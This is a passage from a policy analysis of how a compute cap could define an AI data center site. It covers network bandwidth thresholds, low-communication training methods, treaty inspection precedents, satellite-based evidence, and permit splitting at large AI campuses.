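The delay does matter if the sites split a single copy of the model, because chips that share a copy have to exchange intermediate results many times in every step. If a step required 400 sequential exchanges, the travel time would add 2 seconds at 1,000 kilometers but only 0.2 milliseconds at 100 meters. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep each copy on one campus and use long links only for combining copies. A network test with a threshold based on what split copies need would rarely count more than a single campus as one data center, so it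 would miss training runs that combine copies across campuses.

The cost of a slow link is the time that chips spend waiting. If the sites compute for *t* seconds in each step, exchange updates every *H* steps, and need *T* seconds for each exchange, the chips compute for this share of the time:

*Ht* / (*Ht* + *T*)

In synchronous training *H* is 1. Suppose a step takes 10 seconds of computing. The chips would be busy 3 percent of the time with a 25 Gbit/s link, 11 percent with 100 Gbit/s, 27 percent with 300 Gbit/s (the Commerce proposal's threshold), and 99 percent with 100 Tbit/s. Keeping them busy 90 percent of the time would take 7.2 Tbit/s, or 24 times that threshold.

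A threshold of 300 Gbit/s is strict enough for synchronous training of a model this large, because any link a developer would want to use is far faster. A smaller model needs less bandwidth. With 10¹¹ parameters, the exchange at 300 Gbit/s takes only 2.7 seconds and the chips are busy 79 percent of the time. But a more powerful site finishes each step sooner, so it spends a larger share of its time waiting unless the link gets faster too. If every developer trained synchronously, a regulator could set the threshold at a few hundred Gbit/s without affecting most ordinary connections.

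### Training that exchanges updates rarely

Researchers have spent several years trying to reduce traffic between sites. The best-known method is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training), which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) explains that each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The copies diverge, and the sites periodically combine their updates and continue from the same point. Each exchange is about as large as in synchronous training, but there are far fewer of them.

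That changes the arithmetic completely. For the same model of 10¹² parameters, with one byte for each, two sites would need the following bandwidth to keep their chips computing 90 percent of the time:

| How often the sites exchange updates | If a step takes 10 seconds | If a step takes 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 7,200 Gbit/s | 72,000 Gbit/s |
| Every 128 steps | 56 Gbit/s | 563 Gbit/s |
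| Every 512 steps | 14 Gbit/s | 141 Gbit/s |

With 10-second steps, two sites that exchanged updates every 128 steps could use a link well below the executive order's threshold. If they exchanged updates every 512 steps, the link could be below even the draft treaty's threshold of 25 Gbit/s. Faster sites need faster links, as the right-hand column shows, but a developer can offset this by exchanging updates less often.

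Sites can also keep computing while their updates travel, as in *LACCO* (2026), so a link only has to finish one exchange before the next begins. With 10-second steps, that takes about 6 Gbit/s for updates every 128 steps and 1.6 Gbit/s for updates every 512, speeds that many office buildings have.

All of this assumes that the model learns as well as it would have with constant contact. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compared the methods directly by training a language model on web text with two and four worker nodes. The paper reports perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. It also reports how much data all the nodes sent and received in total:

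| Method | Steps between exchanges | Perplexity, two nodes | Data, two nodes (GB) | Perplexity, four nodes | Data, four nodes (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 1 | 34.13 | 200,000 | 34.12 | 300,000 |
| DiLoCo | 128 | 35.35 | 94.0 | 33.33 | 141.0 |
| DiLoCo | 512 | 36.37 | 23.6 | 35.99 | 35.5 |
| The paper's own method | 128 | 35.48 | 6.7 | 35.48 | 16.8 |

With two nodes, DiLoCo's perplexity was 3.6 percent worse than synchronous training's at 128 steps and 6.6 percent worse at 512. With four nodes, it was 2.3 percent better at 128 steps and 5.5 percent worse at 512. On the paper's image model, DiLoCo beat synchronous training at 128 steps with both two and four nodes, but at 512 steps it did worse with two and better with four. Communicating less shouldn't normally improve learning, so differences of a few percent may be due as much to tuning or chance as to the method. For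 both models, 512 steps did worse than 128.

With two nodes, the paper's method sent 14 times less data than DiLoCo at almost the same perplexity. With four nodes, it sent about 8 times less, and its perplexity was 6 percent worse. If the 14-fold reduction also held for a model with 10¹² parameters, the 56 Gbit/s in the earlier table would fall to about 4 Gbit/s.

The traffic figures need some caution. Exchanging updates 128 times less often should cut traffic by a factor of about 128, but the reported cut is more than 2,100 for the language model and about 220 for the image model. Synchronous training probably sent more data in each exchange than DiLoCo did, or the paper counted the two differently. The comparison between 128 and 512 steps is sound, since traffic falls by the expected factor of four.

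A test with four nodes also can't show what would happen with four campuses. The copies of the model might drift apart more when each site has hundreds of thousands of chips, and the resulting loss might be much larger or much smaller than a few percent. Failed exchanges are a practical problem as well. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* points out that DiLoCo relies on each exchange to remove the differences between the sites' copies, so a failure can make training unstable. The paper proposes letting the sites synchronize partially, as long as their copies stay close to each other. In its experiments, models trained this way were comparable to DiLoCo's or closely matched them, and the chips spent much more of their time computing.

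Work on these weaknesses continues, with *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* published in April 2026 and *LACCO* in November. A legislature writing a cap now should neither assume that infrequent exchanges will work for the largest models nor write a definition that fails if they do. A developer who can't lawfully put more chips in one place might accept a somewhat worse training method if it let them use twice as many chips.

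MIRI's draft has this problem with small clusters. One set of 16 H100s would need two years to perform the 10²⁴ operations at which the draft bans training. A hundred such sets would need 7.3 days if they could work together without losing efficiency, and they would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. Each set would be small enough to escape monitoring by itself. The memory limit is meant to make this harder, because methods like DiLoCo require every site to hold a full copy of the model. If training needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter (four each for the parameter, its gradient and two running averages), 1,280 gigabytes is enough for about 80 billion parameters. Number formats that use fewer bytes would allow larger models.

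### Choosing a bandwidth threshold

A low threshold catches businesses that have nothing to do with joint training. Cloud companies copy their customers' data between data centers so that a fire or power failure at one doesn't destroy it. The draft treaty's limit of 25 Gbit/s is equivalent to 270 terabytes a day, so a company that backed up 300 terabytes a day at a second site would exceed it. Companies also send search results, video and software updates over the same private networks.

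If every such link counted, all of a large cloud company's data centers would become one site, and the site cap would become a cap on companies. The phrase "transitively connected" would make this worse. If site A sends its backups to site B, and site B sends its own to site C, all three would be one site even if A and C had never exchanged anything.

The draft treaty can use such a low figure because exceeding it has milder consequences than it would under a cap. Owners of chips that count as one cluster have to move them into a monitored facility, but can keep them and use them for permitted work. MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s partly because connections outside data centers are slower, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. A cap bans additional chips, and large data centers commonly have faster connections, so it would be a mistake to apply the same figure to a cap without accounting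 for these differences.

A bandwidth threshold high enough to exempt cloud companies misses training that rarely exchanges updates. Synchronous training needs faster links than ordinary cloud traffic, so a regulator could set a threshold between the two, but DiLoCo can need less bandwidth than ordinary traffic does. In the earlier table, two sites that exchange updates every 512 steps need 14 Gbit/s, about half of what the company backing up 300 terabytes a day uses.

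Regulators could try to count only links that connect the chips' own networks and ignore those that serve ordinary business. This rule works well for honest operators, and it is roughly what "dedicated" means in the definition of an inter-site link. But companies can evade it by routing training traffic over a link installed for backups, which may only require changing settings in the network equipment.

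The remaining option is to consider whether the chips work together, as well as how much data the cable can carry. The draft treaty does this by referring to chips "networked to perform workloads together". Two campuses that trained one model over a 2 Gbit/s connection would count as one site under this wording, although a bandwidth threshold would not join them. This is also the closest option to the EU's technical connection, since in both cases the parts belong to one process.

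"Workloads" is too broad for a cap, however. AI companies commonly answer users' questions with the same model from many data centers at once. That is joint work in an ordinary sense, and counting it would again turn the cap into a limit on companies. A better condition would cover only work that changes the parameters of the same model. The draft treaty already has a suitable term, "training run", which it defines as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, whether in initial training or later adjustment.

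Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores for the results, would still be a difficult case, because one site can generate the attempts while another uses them to update the model. Sending the attempts takes little bandwidth. A billion tokens (word fragments) a second, at four bytes each, would need 32 Gbit/s. The site that generates the attempts never changes a parameter, but the run couldn't proceed without it. A cap on training runs should count both sites for as long as one is supplying attempts to the other, but not a site that sold the developer a finished collection of text a year earlier.

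A bandwidth threshold cannot catch a developer who carries updates between sites on portable drives. Each update in these examples is 10¹² bytes, which fits on one drive. Two sites that exchanged updates every 512 ten-second steps would have to swap drives every 85 minutes, which is tedious but possible for neighboring buildings. Swapping once a day would mean 8,640 steps between exchanges, about 17 times the longest interval in the 2025 comparison. A rule that covers joint training would also apply to updates carried on drives, but the regulator would have to find out about them.

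A condition about joint work is harder to enforce than one about bandwidth. Inspectors can look at the fiber and the equipment that determines its capacity, but whether the traffic belongs to a training run depends on what the chips at each end are computing. Operators could encrypt the traffic, and if the sites exchanged data only rarely, the volume would not stand out from a nightly backup. Inspectors would need access to the sites' records or chips, which a treaty would have to secure through its inspection rules. Under domestic law, a company that concealed a joint run would at least risk an employee reporting it.

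A workable network test would probably use both conditions. It would presume that two sites are one data center if the dedicated links between their chips exceed a high threshold, perhaps 1 Tbit/s, and let the developer prove otherwise. Below the threshold, it would count them as one only if they took part in the same training run. The threshold would still need revision as methods improve. The executive order told the Commerce Secretary to update its conditions regularly, and the draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the size of a covered cluster immediately, for up to 30 days, if waiting would create a security risk. A per-site cap needs a slower procedure because a change could make existing sites unlawful.

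### Links that come later

Buildings take years to plan and construct, but developers can add a link between them afterward. A company could build two campuses with 400,000 H100e each, hundreds of kilometers apart, and show the regulator that nothing connects them. Both would be lawful under a cap of 500,000 H100e. Once both are running, the company could lease fiber between them.

A company may be able to add capacity between two sites without laying new cable. Owners usually put more strands of fiber into a cable than they need at first, and they can raise the capacity of a strand by replacing the equipment at its ends. The capacity in use at the time of a permit hearing is therefore a poor guide to what the same cable could carry a few months later.

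Counting every link that a developer *could* make would go too far over long distances, because almost every large data center has access to fiber and nearly all of them would merge into one site. The rule is more reasonable over short distances. Operators of two halls on the same campus could pull a cable through an existing duct in days, so a missing cable is weak evidence that the halls are separate. Regulators could treat neighboring halls with the same user as connected unless their networks are so different that joining them would take months.

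For distant sites, it is fairer to treat the connection itself as the violation. The cap would apply on the day a link or a joint run puts the combined total above the limit, and the developer would have to give notice beforehand. The Commerce proposal offers a model for that notice. Companies would have reported their plans for the next six months each quarter, including any plan to acquire or develop a cluster above the threshold, and would then have had 30 days to answer the agency's questions. A cap could require the same notice for any new link between two large sites. The draft treaty would also require governments to register the interconnects of their declared clusters and update the register at least every 90 days.

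Unlike a control test, this rule gives responsibility to companies that know the facts. A landlord can't see which other halls its tenant rents, but connecting two private networks requires the operators of both. If two rival developers joined their campuses for a single run, both would know and could answer for the total compute. A company may not know, however, that its partner's campus is also linked to another site, so each company should have to disclose its other links before the connection goes live.

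A treaty needs a different approach, because a government that decides to break it will not give notice. Sites already linked by spare fiber might need only new equipment to work together, while remote sites might need months of digging to lay fiber. If the work requires sites to exchange data only rarely, they could start almost at once over their existing connections. A network test that counts only existing high-capacity links would therefore underestimate what the government could do.

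Some sites will already have links when a cap takes effect. Under a network test, Fairwater's two campuses would count together. Microsoft could disconnect them so that they count separately, although the Atlanta campus alone would still exceed the illustrative limit. Disconnecting two sites is much cheaper than moving chips, which makes the rule easier to accept, but reconnecting them would be just as cheap. A regulator that accepts disconnection as a remedy would have to require the removal of the equipment at both ends, and would need a way to detect whether it had been reinstalled.

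## Letting governments declare the site and inspectors test it

A regulator who applies a distance, control or network test needs facts that are often private, such as who has reserved a hall or whether a company has reinstalled the equipment on a disconnected fiber. Under a declared-site test, governments must supply those facts when they apply the treaty's general definition of a site to their own territory.

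This approach is attractive because a government can order companies to hand over leases and network plans, while a foreign inspector usually can't. The declaration also gives inspectors a specific claim they can disprove. If they find a cable between two halls that the government declared unconnected, they have shown that the declaration is false, even if they never learn what the cable carried.

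Since the late 1990s, chemical and nuclear inspectors have tested site boundaries that governments declare. In both fields the boundary mainly determines which buildings inspectors may enter. Under a compute cap it would also determine how many chips a developer may install, so a government would have much more reason to draw it favorably. The chemical and nuclear treaties do not deal with AI computing, so the comparisons with data centers below are inferences.

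### Chemical plants and operational control

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), also checks ordinary factories that make or use certain chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines these factories at three levels:

- A **unit** is the equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical.
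- A **plant** is "a relatively self-contained area, structure or building" that contains one or more units and whatever directly serves them, such as a control laboratory.
- A **plant site** is "the local integration of one or more plants" under "one operational control". It includes common infrastructure such as utilities, warehouses and repair shops.

In a data center, the unit might be a group of connected servers, the plant a hall or building, and the plant site a campus. A per-site cap would apply to the plant site.

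The treaty doesn't define operational control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin for American companies, suggests looking for whoever is responsible for budgets, costs and production planning. A company starts with the plant it has to declare and moves up its organization chart to that level of management. It then counts every plant in the same place under that management, including those that handle no declared chemicals.

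The plant site often differs from the area inside the fence. A tenant with its own management is outside the site even if its building is in the middle of the complex, and so is a plant across town that receives chemicals by truck. Common infrastructure is part of the site no matter who runs it.

These rules would suit a campus that a landlord leases to tenants. At Fayetteville, Microsoft's four buildings and any power equipment that QTS runs for them would form one plant site, and another tenant's halls would form a second.

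However, a company's organization chart is a poor basis for a cap. The bureau lets companies draw operational control along business groups. Suppose a company has 900,000 H100e on one campus and divides them equally between a research division and a cloud division with separate budgets. It could declare two plant sites of 450,000 each, both under the illustrative cap of 500,000, without moving any chips. The chemical treaty can tolerate this because inspectors can visit both sites. A compute treaty would have to assign operational control to the parent company.

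### Nuclear sites and essential services

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. Its Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a country's inspection agreement, gives inspectors more information and wider access. They can enter any building on a declared site at two or 24 hours' notice.

Article 18 of the protocol defines a site as the area a government marks out in its design information for a nuclear facility. The site also includes nearby installations "for the provision or use of essential services", such as waste treatment plants and shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. According to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), the purpose is to stop anyone from hiding nuclear work beside a declared facility and using its staff,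 equipment and services. An undeclared hall beside a data center could likewise use the campus's substation, cooling and technicians.

The IAEA tells governments to ignore ownership when they decide whether a building belongs to a site. They should include a neighboring building that provides an essential service, such as a training center or computing services. They may leave out ordinary utilities, such as an electrical substation, if these are elsewhere. Most sites are one continuous area, but a site can have two or more separate parts.

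The guidelines include sample declarations from an imaginary country, Ruritania. In one, a government agency leases a third of an enrichment research building and later half of it, and the building remains part of the site in both cases. In the same sample, Ruritania has moved the boundary to leave out three buildings where uranium ore was once studied. It explains that the work ended, that private companies in other fields bought the buildings, and that the new owners are willing to meet the inspectors.

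The samples suggest that selling a data center hall should remove it from a site only if the hall's work also changes. A developer that sold a hall to an investment fund and then rented back all of the hall's computing would still have to declare the hall. The essential-services rule would also cover a hall whose chips generate attempts for a reinforcement learning run next door, even though that hall never updates the model.

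Applied literally, though, the nuclear definition could combine unrelated companies into one site. If two rival developers rent halls from the same landlord and share a cooling plant, both halls could count as part of the cooling plant's site. The chemical treaty avoids this by requiring a site to be under one operational control. A compute treaty could apply the same rule when counting chips and still let inspectors enter every building that shares services such as cooling.

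### How inspectors dispute a boundary

Under the Additional Protocol, a disagreement about a site's boundary can go through several steps:

1. The government sends a map of the site within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, with the size and use of every building, and updates it by 15 May each year.
2. The IAEA checks the declaration against other information, including satellite images, and can ask for clarification. It recommends that governments explain any odd boundary, such as one that seems to bend around a building.
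3. If the IAEA suspects that a place outside the boundary is functionally related to the site, it can ask what happens there. The government must make "every reasonable effort" to answer.
4. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the IAEA can use it to plan a visit.
5. The boundary stays where it is unless the government changes it, which it can do in its next annual update.

In the Ruritanian samples, the agency asks about a machine tool factory and two warehouses 2.4 kilometers from one site, and about a steel vessel factory 7.8 kilometers from another. Inspectors can therefore pursue a suspicion well beyond the fence, but they can't redraw the site's boundary. That limit is acceptable in nuclear inspections because inspectors can visit a suspicious building without deciding whether it belongs to the site. Under a compute cap, someone has to decide which buildings belong, because the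 answer can determine whether a campus is lawful.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member country can ask the OPCW to carry out a challenge inspection of a place in another member country. The request sets a perimeter, and if the inspected country proposes a different one, it negotiates the final perimeter with the inspectors. This procedure settles where one inspection takes place, but not how a government must declare its factories.

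Routine chemical inspections have produced boundary disputes. Guidance from the UK government (2016) describes their aim as checking that a plant site's declaration is accurate, which is difficult if the inspectors and the declaring government disagree about what the site includes. The U.S. Embassy in The Hague's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC): Delineation of Industry Plants and Plant Sites* (2003), an unclassified cable, reports that this question was behind many past difficulties in inspections of American companies. It adds that later inspections had resolved all of them, but that the OPCW's teams still handled boundaries inconsistently.

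On 2 October 2003, a Commerce Department official explained the American method to most of the OPCW's inspection team leaders. Some supported it, while others insisted that inspectors should always start from the fence line, regardless of ownership or operational control. The cable gives only the American account and names no factory, so we can't tell from it who was right in any particular case. It does show that six years after the treaty took effect, its inspectors were split between a property test and a control test. If a compute treaty left the definition of "site" for later, its inspectors would probably have the same disagreement.

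The embassy attributed much of the misunderstanding to American law, which limits how far the government can question companies about their declarations and when it can search their premises without a warrant. Similar limits would probably weaken a declared-site test for data centers unless Congress required companies to disclose leases, reserved capacity and network links, and let officials check them.

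### What outsiders can see of a campus

Inspectors need independent evidence to compare with a declaration. Epoch AI has shown that anyone with satellite images and an internet connection can gather much of it. Epoch looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling equipment usually appears as rectangular units with fans, beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators stand in rows along the walls. A substation looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on top, although in China it is often inside a building.

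Epoch estimates IT power from the cooling equipment, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. It identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and estimates the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It divides the total by an allowance for heat from other equipment. For a Google building in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, Epoch estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow in the building's permit implies about 212 megawatts.

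The method depends on recognizing the cooling equipment. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, about four times its current figure for the one running building. Some buildings, including those of Amazon's standard design, have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

Permits are a separate check. Air permits list the number and capacity of backup generators, and applications often include blueprints, an address, the facility's owner and the number of planned buildings. At Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of total power per building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Permits help less where local authorities don't publish them, and companies sometimes change their plans after filing.

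For a boundary dispute, the evidence is much better on some facts than on others:

| Fact about a campus | Evidence available to outsiders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps, roads and fences between halls | Satellite images | Images don't show underground connections |
| Shared power supply | Substations, generators, permits | Two halls can share a substation and nothing else |
| IT power | Cooling equipment, permits | Some cooling equipment is hidden or hard to identify |
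| Planned buildings | Permits, cleared land | Plans change |
| Chip owner | Company statements, sometimes permits | A permit may name only the building's owner |
| User | Company statements | Rental agreements are often secret |
| Network between halls | Very little | Cables run underground or inside buildings |

An outsider could therefore apply a distance test with almost no help, but would often lack the evidence for a control test and nearly always lack it for a network test. Even Epoch's grouping, which is based on nearness and a shared owner or operator, depends on facts that images don't show.

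Epoch's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in 80 percent of cases. If its estimates of computing capacity were equally accurate, a campus that it put at 500,000 H100e could easily have anywhere from 357,000 to 700,000. If overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, inspectors would need an estimate of about 700,000 to be 90 percent confident that a campus exceeded a cap of 500,000. Uncertainty about the type of chip would raise that figure further. Satellite images can reveal that a campus has twice its allowance, but not that it is 10 percent over.

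Outsiders also don't know about every campus. Epoch estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

The missing 54 percent isn't necessarily hidden. Most of the data centers in the database are in the United States, and Epoch concentrates on large ones that opened in 2024 or later. A treaty inspectorate with more money and staff could probably find many of the others. But because coverage is low, the inspectorate would at first have to rely on governments' declarations for much of its information.

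### Declaring data centers and inspecting links

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that declared uses of large-scale AI compute follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centers. A site boundary can blur the distinction between these tasks. If a government leaves a hall out of a campus and declares nothing about it, satellites can see the building, but outsiders don't know what its chips are doing.

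A declaration for data centers could follow the nuclear format, with a map and an entry for each building. Each entry would need to give the number and type of chips, the IT power, and the names of the chip owner, operator and user. The declaration would also have to list every fiber link that leaves a hall, with its capacity and endpoint. Under MIRI's draft treaty, governments would register the interconnects of their declared clusters. Inspectors could then visit a hall and compare the cables that enter it with the list. They couldn't do this from a satellite image, but the check requires no new technology.

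Finding out what a cable carries is harder. To check what a cluster has computed, Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that both sides have examined and trust. The taps would intercept the data that chips exchange so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. On a fiber link between two declared sites, taps could be used more narrowly to show that the sites were not training a model together. Operators would have to let the taps read encrypted traffic. Engineers could add some versions to existing hardware, but the strongest would require new equipment next to the chips.

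Inspectors might also detect a joint run through what the paper calls compute accounting, comparing the work an operator declares with the work its chips could have done. Suppose a government declares a hall with 400,000 H100e as a separate site, and its operator reports training a model there in 30 days. If the chips were busy half the time, they could have performed about 10²⁷ operations. If training took 2 × 10²⁷, the chips would have had to run nonstop at almost full speed, so other chips almost certainly did some of the work. This method could expose a joint run even if the sites exchanged their updates on portable drives. It works only if inspectors can establish how much computation the training actually took, for example by repeating parts of it on computers they trust.

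In the near term, people may be a better source of information than equipment. The paper recommends protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff, both of which other inspection systems have used. Connecting two campuses takes network engineers at each end, and training a model across them takes more people who know that both are involved. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of these methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

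The technical methods are not ready. A July 2025 working paper that drew on 18 expert interviews found plausible ways around every obstacle it identified, but concluded that governments could probably evade monitoring based on chips, taps or sensors until researchers made substantial progress. It treats satellite images and public information only as supplements. A compute treaty signed soon would have to rely on declarations, visits and interviews, with network taps added later.

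Inspections could also expose trade secrets and military work. The nuclear guidelines allow for managed access, in which the government limits what inspectors see but still has to let them answer their question. In one Ruritanian sample, a manufacturer would cover its proprietary machines during a visit. Managed access would probably suit Colossus 2, where the US military reportedly runs classified work. Inspectors could count the racks and trace the cables there without seeing any model or data.

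### Governments that draw boundaries to suit themselves

A government whose companies want more chips has an incentive to declare small sites. The United States, for example, could try to bring Colossus 2 under the illustrative cap by declaring its three buildings separately. If the United States and China both wanted larger campuses, each could accept the other's small sites, and the cap would fail without either country breaking the treaty.

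The chemical system gives companies some reason to draw wide boundaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that a complex with four business groups would have trouble justifying 20 plant sites, each of which could be inspected separately. A favorable report on a larger site also makes a return visit less likely. These are good reasons for a chemical company, but they would hardly matter to an AI developer, because a second allowance of 500,000 H100e would let it build about 400 megawatts more at Abilene's ratio of power to computing. That expansion would cost about $15 billion at Epoch's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and a developer willing to spend that much won't be put off by a few more inspections.

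A better definition would leave governments less discretion. The treaty could presume that neighboring halls with the same user or parent company are one site unless the government proves otherwise. Governments would still draw the boundaries, but they would have to justify each exception. Outsiders could spot many suspicious boundaries, because a line between two halls that share a substation and a cooling plant is easy to see on a map. MIRI's draft goes further and counts all chips in one place together.

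A compute treaty would also have to settle disputes faster than the nuclear system does. In the Ruritanian sample, the government takes 34 days to answer a question about buildings outside its sites, and any change to the boundary waits for the next annual update. With 900,000 H100e busy half the time, a developer could perform 10²⁷ operations in 13 days. The treaty could remove the benefit of delay by counting disputed halls as one data center until the dispute was settled. Until then, the developer could not install more chips or use the halls for the same training run.

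Under the IAEA's approach, only the government can move the site boundary, which would give it the last word on its own compliance. To avoid that, the inspectorate or a panel of other members would need the power to overrule the government, and governments may resist this more than the inspections themselves. The treaty could also treat refusing to answer questions or admit inspectors as a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already presume the worst when a government won't cooperate.

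None of this would stop a government that expelled the inspectors and connected its campuses openly. But other members would still have its last declaration, which would list how many chips it had, where they were and which cables ran between them. They could use that list to estimate how soon the government could complete a large training run.

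## Phased expansion and projects split to stay under a threshold

A regulator can use a boundary test to decide which buildings count as one site, but developers keep building for years afterward. A campus that complies with a cap when its first hall opens may be far over the limit when the last one does. Air regulators face the same problem when a plant expands, and they have rules against dividing one expansion into several small ones. These rules cover turbines and generators, not chips, but data centers now build their own power plants, and some recent disputes over splitting projects involve the largest AI campuses.

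### Abilene's two rounds of permits

Texas has three levels of air permit, according to the University of Houston's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede*. A permit by rule is for the smallest sources, but it can cover dozens of emergency generators without notice to neighbors. A standard permit lets a company register a power plant within weeks, also without notice, if its emissions are below the major-source threshold. Above that threshold, the company needs a major permit, which involves environmental reviews, strict pollution controls and public comment.

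In 2024 the developers of the Stargate campus in Abilene used permits by rule and standard permits to get approval for 10 gas turbines and 62 diesel generators. The following year they applied for a major permit for 41 more turbines and 18 more generators. The application proposed about 760 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, three times the usual threshold of 250, according to the *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ). Deceleration's *Abilene Longhorn Data Center Public Hearing Called for Dec. 21* (2026) reports that the draft permit would add 1,330 megawatts of generating capacity, and that TCEQ scheduled a public meeting on it for 21 December 2026.

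Bruce Buckheit, the former head of air enforcement at EPA, told Floodlight that "all of this should have been rolled into one permit" and that the staggered applications could violate EPA policy. James Doty, who worked at TCEQ for nearly 30 years, doubted that the developers had suddenly decided to expand. Crusoe, the campus's developer, said the turbines would provide only backup power, although their permits allow them to run continuously. That bears on how much the turbines will pollute but doesn't explain why the applications came separately.

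Public statements show that the developers planned a large campus from the start. In a 2024 press release, Crusoe called the first buildings the "first phase" of a development that would grow to 1.2 gigawatts. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* reports that the developers claimed in promotional material from May 2025 that they would have 1.2 gigawatts under contract by the end of the year. These statements are good evidence that the developers planned eight buildings, but much weaker evidence that they planned 51 turbines, because a campus can get its power from the grid and Abilene has a 1-gigawatt substation.

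A single application would have mattered more for the original power plant than for the expansion. At 760 tons, the expansion needs a major permit even on its own. The original plant's 10 turbines and 62 generators would have gone through the same review, and neighbors could have objected before anyone built them. Texas allowed this equipment to emit about 1,000 tons a year, but that total combines several pollutants and the threshold applies to each separately, so it doesn't prove that the original plant should have had a major permit.

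The applications also came from different companies. Crusoe Energy Systems applied for the expansion, while TCEQ's summary of another application, to change five of the existing turbines, lists the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association as the applicant. Meszaros (2025), an environmental consultant, told TCEQ in a letter, *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*, that the association had taken over the site in June 2025. The association's official contacts had Crusoe email addresses. A regulator who searched by company name could have missed the connection, but TCEQ gives each place a permanent number, and all three filings have the same one. A compute cap would need a similar number that stays with the land when the owner changes.

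### Project Jupiter's two power plants

The power plant in Abilene came in stages, but the developers of Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle in southern New Mexico, divided theirs by location. In late 2025 an affiliate of BorderPlex Digital Assets, the developer, applied for permits for two gas-fired microgrids, power systems that can run independently of the public grid. According to the Albuquerque Journal's *Project Jupiter permit applications forecast massive carbon fuel use*, one would emit 248.9 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and the other 249.97. Each was below the 250-ton threshold, but together they would have emitted almost 499 tons.

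The state's Air Quality Bureau treated the two microgrids as separate sources because their parcels didn't touch, while acknowledging that both would power the same campus. That reasoning is incomplete because the federal test covers properties that are "contiguous or adjacent", so a regulator must also consider whether parcels that don't touch are near each other. The microgrids would have been about 1.25 miles apart. The bureau might have reached the same result under EPA's current reading of "adjacent", which ignores whether facilities work together.

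BorderPlex said large AI clusters need their buildings very close together, which left room for power plants only in two separate places. Colin Cox, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, told the Journal that the developers were trying to avoid regulation, "or at least that's the result of this." In Microgrid Knowledge's *Blurred Lines* (2025), he argued that a strip of land between two plants shouldn't matter when the same owner runs both to power the same facilities.

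The shape of the land could explain why there were two plants, but not why the estimates were 1.1 tons and 0.03 tons below the threshold. Those margins suggest that somebody sized the plants or limited their operation with the threshold in mind, which is legal if the two plants really are separate sources.

Nobody had to settle that question, because the developers changed their plans. Bowling (2026), in *NM Project Jupiter data center developers announce new plans for generating power*, reported in April that BorderPlex and Oracle would replace both gas plants with a single microgrid of fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it. The microgrid would have a capacity of 2.46 gigawatts, according to KRWG's *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (2026). The New Mexico Supreme Court paused the permit hearing in August and let it resume in September. The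 state had until 23 November to decide on the permit. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) reported on 30 October that neither the environment department nor a hearing officer was willing to rule officially on whether that timetable was realistic.

BorderPlex's explanation also suggests that computing is harder to split up than power generation. A developer can put two power plants a mile apart and run cables to the same buildings with little effect on how either plant performs. Moving half the chips a mile away would hurt performance more, because chips that share one copy of a model have to exchange results constantly. A compute cap with a sensible distance test would therefore be harder to evade by spreading out than the air threshold was.

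### Estimates just below the threshold

CyrusOne got a permit for hundreds of generators at a data center in Whitney, Texas, after estimating that they would emit 249.1 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The emissions limit on Vantage's generators at one of its disputed San Antonio campuses was 0.2 tons below the threshold that applied there at the time. Floodlight identified at least 38 Texas data centers that had received minor permits for on-site power since 2024. More than half of the annual emissions estimates their owners gave regulators were "just shy" of a threshold that would have required public input and a more detailed review.

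The finding shows that companies know where the thresholds are and plan for them, but it can't show that they split projects. Floodlight doesn't define "just shy", so the group could include estimates of 249 tons or of 220. The analysis also covers only data centers with minor permits, so it leaves out any company that estimated 260 tons and applied for a major permit. Proving that estimates cluster unnaturally would require those cases too, to compare the number of estimates just above the threshold with the number just below.

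Even a proven cluster would have an innocent explanation. EPA lets a company stay below a threshold by accepting a binding limit on its emissions, which makes the site a "synthetic minor source." For example, if 100 generators would emit 500 tons a year running 100 hours each, a limit of 49.8 hours each brings the total down to 249 tons. An owner who expects to need the generators for only 20 hours might still ask for 49.8, because the higher limit has no drawback and the extra hours could be useful in a long power failure. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as a loan application or an email that describes a bigger plant.

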